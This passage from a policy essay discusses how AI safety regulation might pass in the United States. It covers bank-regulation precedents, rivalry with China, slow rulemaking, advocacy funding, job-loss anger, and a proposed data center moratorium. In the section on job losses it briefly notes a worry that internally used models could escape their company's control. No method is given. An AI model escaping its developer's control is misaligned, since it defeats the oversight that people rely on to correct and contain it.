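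A crash followed by a bailout might make people as angry as they were in 2009, and is one of the events Culpepper expects to produce regulation. But the anger would be about money, so Congress would be more likely to respond with rules on debt, accounting or bank lending than with tests for dangerous models.

The argument about China is harder to assess. Culpepper calls it "just a red herring" and thinks politicians are really afraid of damaging an economy that depends on AI investment. But Leicht argues that if the United States stopped developing its best models for a few years, China could use the time to build up its own chip industry, and the race would then resume without one of America's main advantages. A treaty would also have to limit Chinese chip production, which he thinks would be extraordinarily difficult to verify.

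The Basel Committee shows that competing countries can agree on safety standards, but its agreements did not involve giving up a military advantage. Rivalry with China is therefore a much stronger argument against slowing AI development than against outside audits or protecting models from theft. Audits take little time, and protection against theft would help keep China from getting American models.

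The slow pace of rulemaking is a bigger problem for AI than it was for banking. Most of the Volcker rule did not apply until five years after Congress passed Dodd-Frank. An AI rule that took as long and began to apply today would implement a law passed in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT was released. Leicht notes that a movement built around a fixed demand, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4, would already be out of date. Congress could let an agency update a rule's thresholds, but that would also give companies more chances to lobby for weaker ones.

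Supporters of AI regulation are better funded, relative to their opponents, than supporters of bank regulation were after 2008. Better Markets and Occupy the SEC had tiny budgets compared with the banks', whereas groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent Leading the Future's side in the 2026 elections. Leicht thinks this makes a negotiated compromise more realistic than it was in earlier fights with powerful industries. But much of the money came from Anthropic, whose draft bill in October was weaker than the proposals already before Congress.

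### Could anger about jobs leave dangerous models untouched?

Job losses are the most common worry about AI, and the obvious response would be to stop companies from replacing workers with it. Leicht thinks unemployment of 10% would certainly lead to limits on the use of AI, but not necessarily on its development. If the law kept AI agents out of offices, developers could use the computing power this freed up to build better models.

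That could make some dangers worse. Safety researchers worry most about accidents involving models that a company uses internally. Criminals or foreign governments might steal these models, or the models might escape the company's control. A ban on office agents would also deprive developers of the experience they gain from releasing weaker models first. This prediction is based on incentives and is untested, because unemployment isn't close to 10%.

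In other industries, though, public concern about one problem has helped pass rules about another. Thalidomide made people afraid of unsafe drugs, and that fear also helped pass a requirement, already in Kefauver's bill, that drugs be effective. Anger about AI's effect on jobs could likewise help pass safety rules if the bill advancing through the legislature included them.

A bill announced in March 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban new AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the ban as a way to keep humanity safe. According to Purser, it would last until Congress required the government to review AI products before release, protected workers and electricity customers, let communities veto data centers, ended subsidies for them and required union labour. Purser calls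 this a progressive "grab bag" and thinks that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

The bill has had little support. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026). In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause.

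There is little direct evidence that broad anger wins votes for safety bills. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, endorsed California's SB 1047 in 2024 (Understanding AI, *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*). But it would be hard to show that the union changed any votes in the Legislature.

### Should safety advocates join the wider backlash?

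The case for an alliance starts with how many people each cause can mobilise. The largest AI safety protest in American history drew about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Six months earlier, hundreds attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a single data center. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings that AI could wipe out humanity did worst in every demographic group.

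Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI and that organised groups will shape them. He says that if safety advocates stay out of ordinary politics, the laws will not address their concerns.

Leicht replies that broad coalitions are good at blocking policies but can't agree on which ones to adopt. His example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The opponents ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree on opposing the ban. He also thinks senators took the opposition seriously because it looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors organise a movement, politicians may start to dismiss even genuine public concern as something the donors paid for.

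SB 1047 is a problem for Leicht's preferred strategy. As *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out, the bill was fairly mild and applied only to very large or expensive models, but it still met fierce opposition. Companies may reject even moderate demands if they expect to win without compromising. Leicht answers that they should fear what an angry public would do to them later. This is a reasonable argument, but it means that his quiet negotiations also depend on public anger, and that somebody has to keep that threat credible.

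His approach also delays the public's say on a technology that affects everyone, which he admits troubles him. He argues that elected representatives should have until at least the next presidential election to find a solution, and that voters can then judge the result.

An alliance could also damage the safety cause by making it look partisan. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post by someone who also fears superintelligent AI, warns that people will associate safety with left-wing politics and exaggerated claims about water. A reader of Purser's article answered that such a bill introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger risks, and that they may listen because the bill addresses their concerns.

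The evidence so far is mixed. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast seems to have widened during 2026, as the post's author feared. But the proposals in Congress became stronger over the same months, and the strictest has a Republican sponsor.

The possible allies also disagree with each other. Gage distinguishes safety groups, which want both parties to support binding rules, from populists, who want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI companies. The two sides have sometimes backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a super PAC led by a prominent safety advocate supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. Unions are divided too, because data centers provide work for the building trades while AI threatens office jobs (*The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor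 Movement*, Jacobin, 2026). Many critics on the left think AI companies exaggerate what their models can do, whereas safety advocates are alarmed by how quickly the models are improving.

These disagreements matter less when a coalition forms around one written proposal. The groups that won the consumer bureau after 2008 also had different priorities. Leicht himself recommends narrow organisations that speak for a particular group. He praises Encode, which began as a youth organisation and has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Encode also helped sponsor SB 53.
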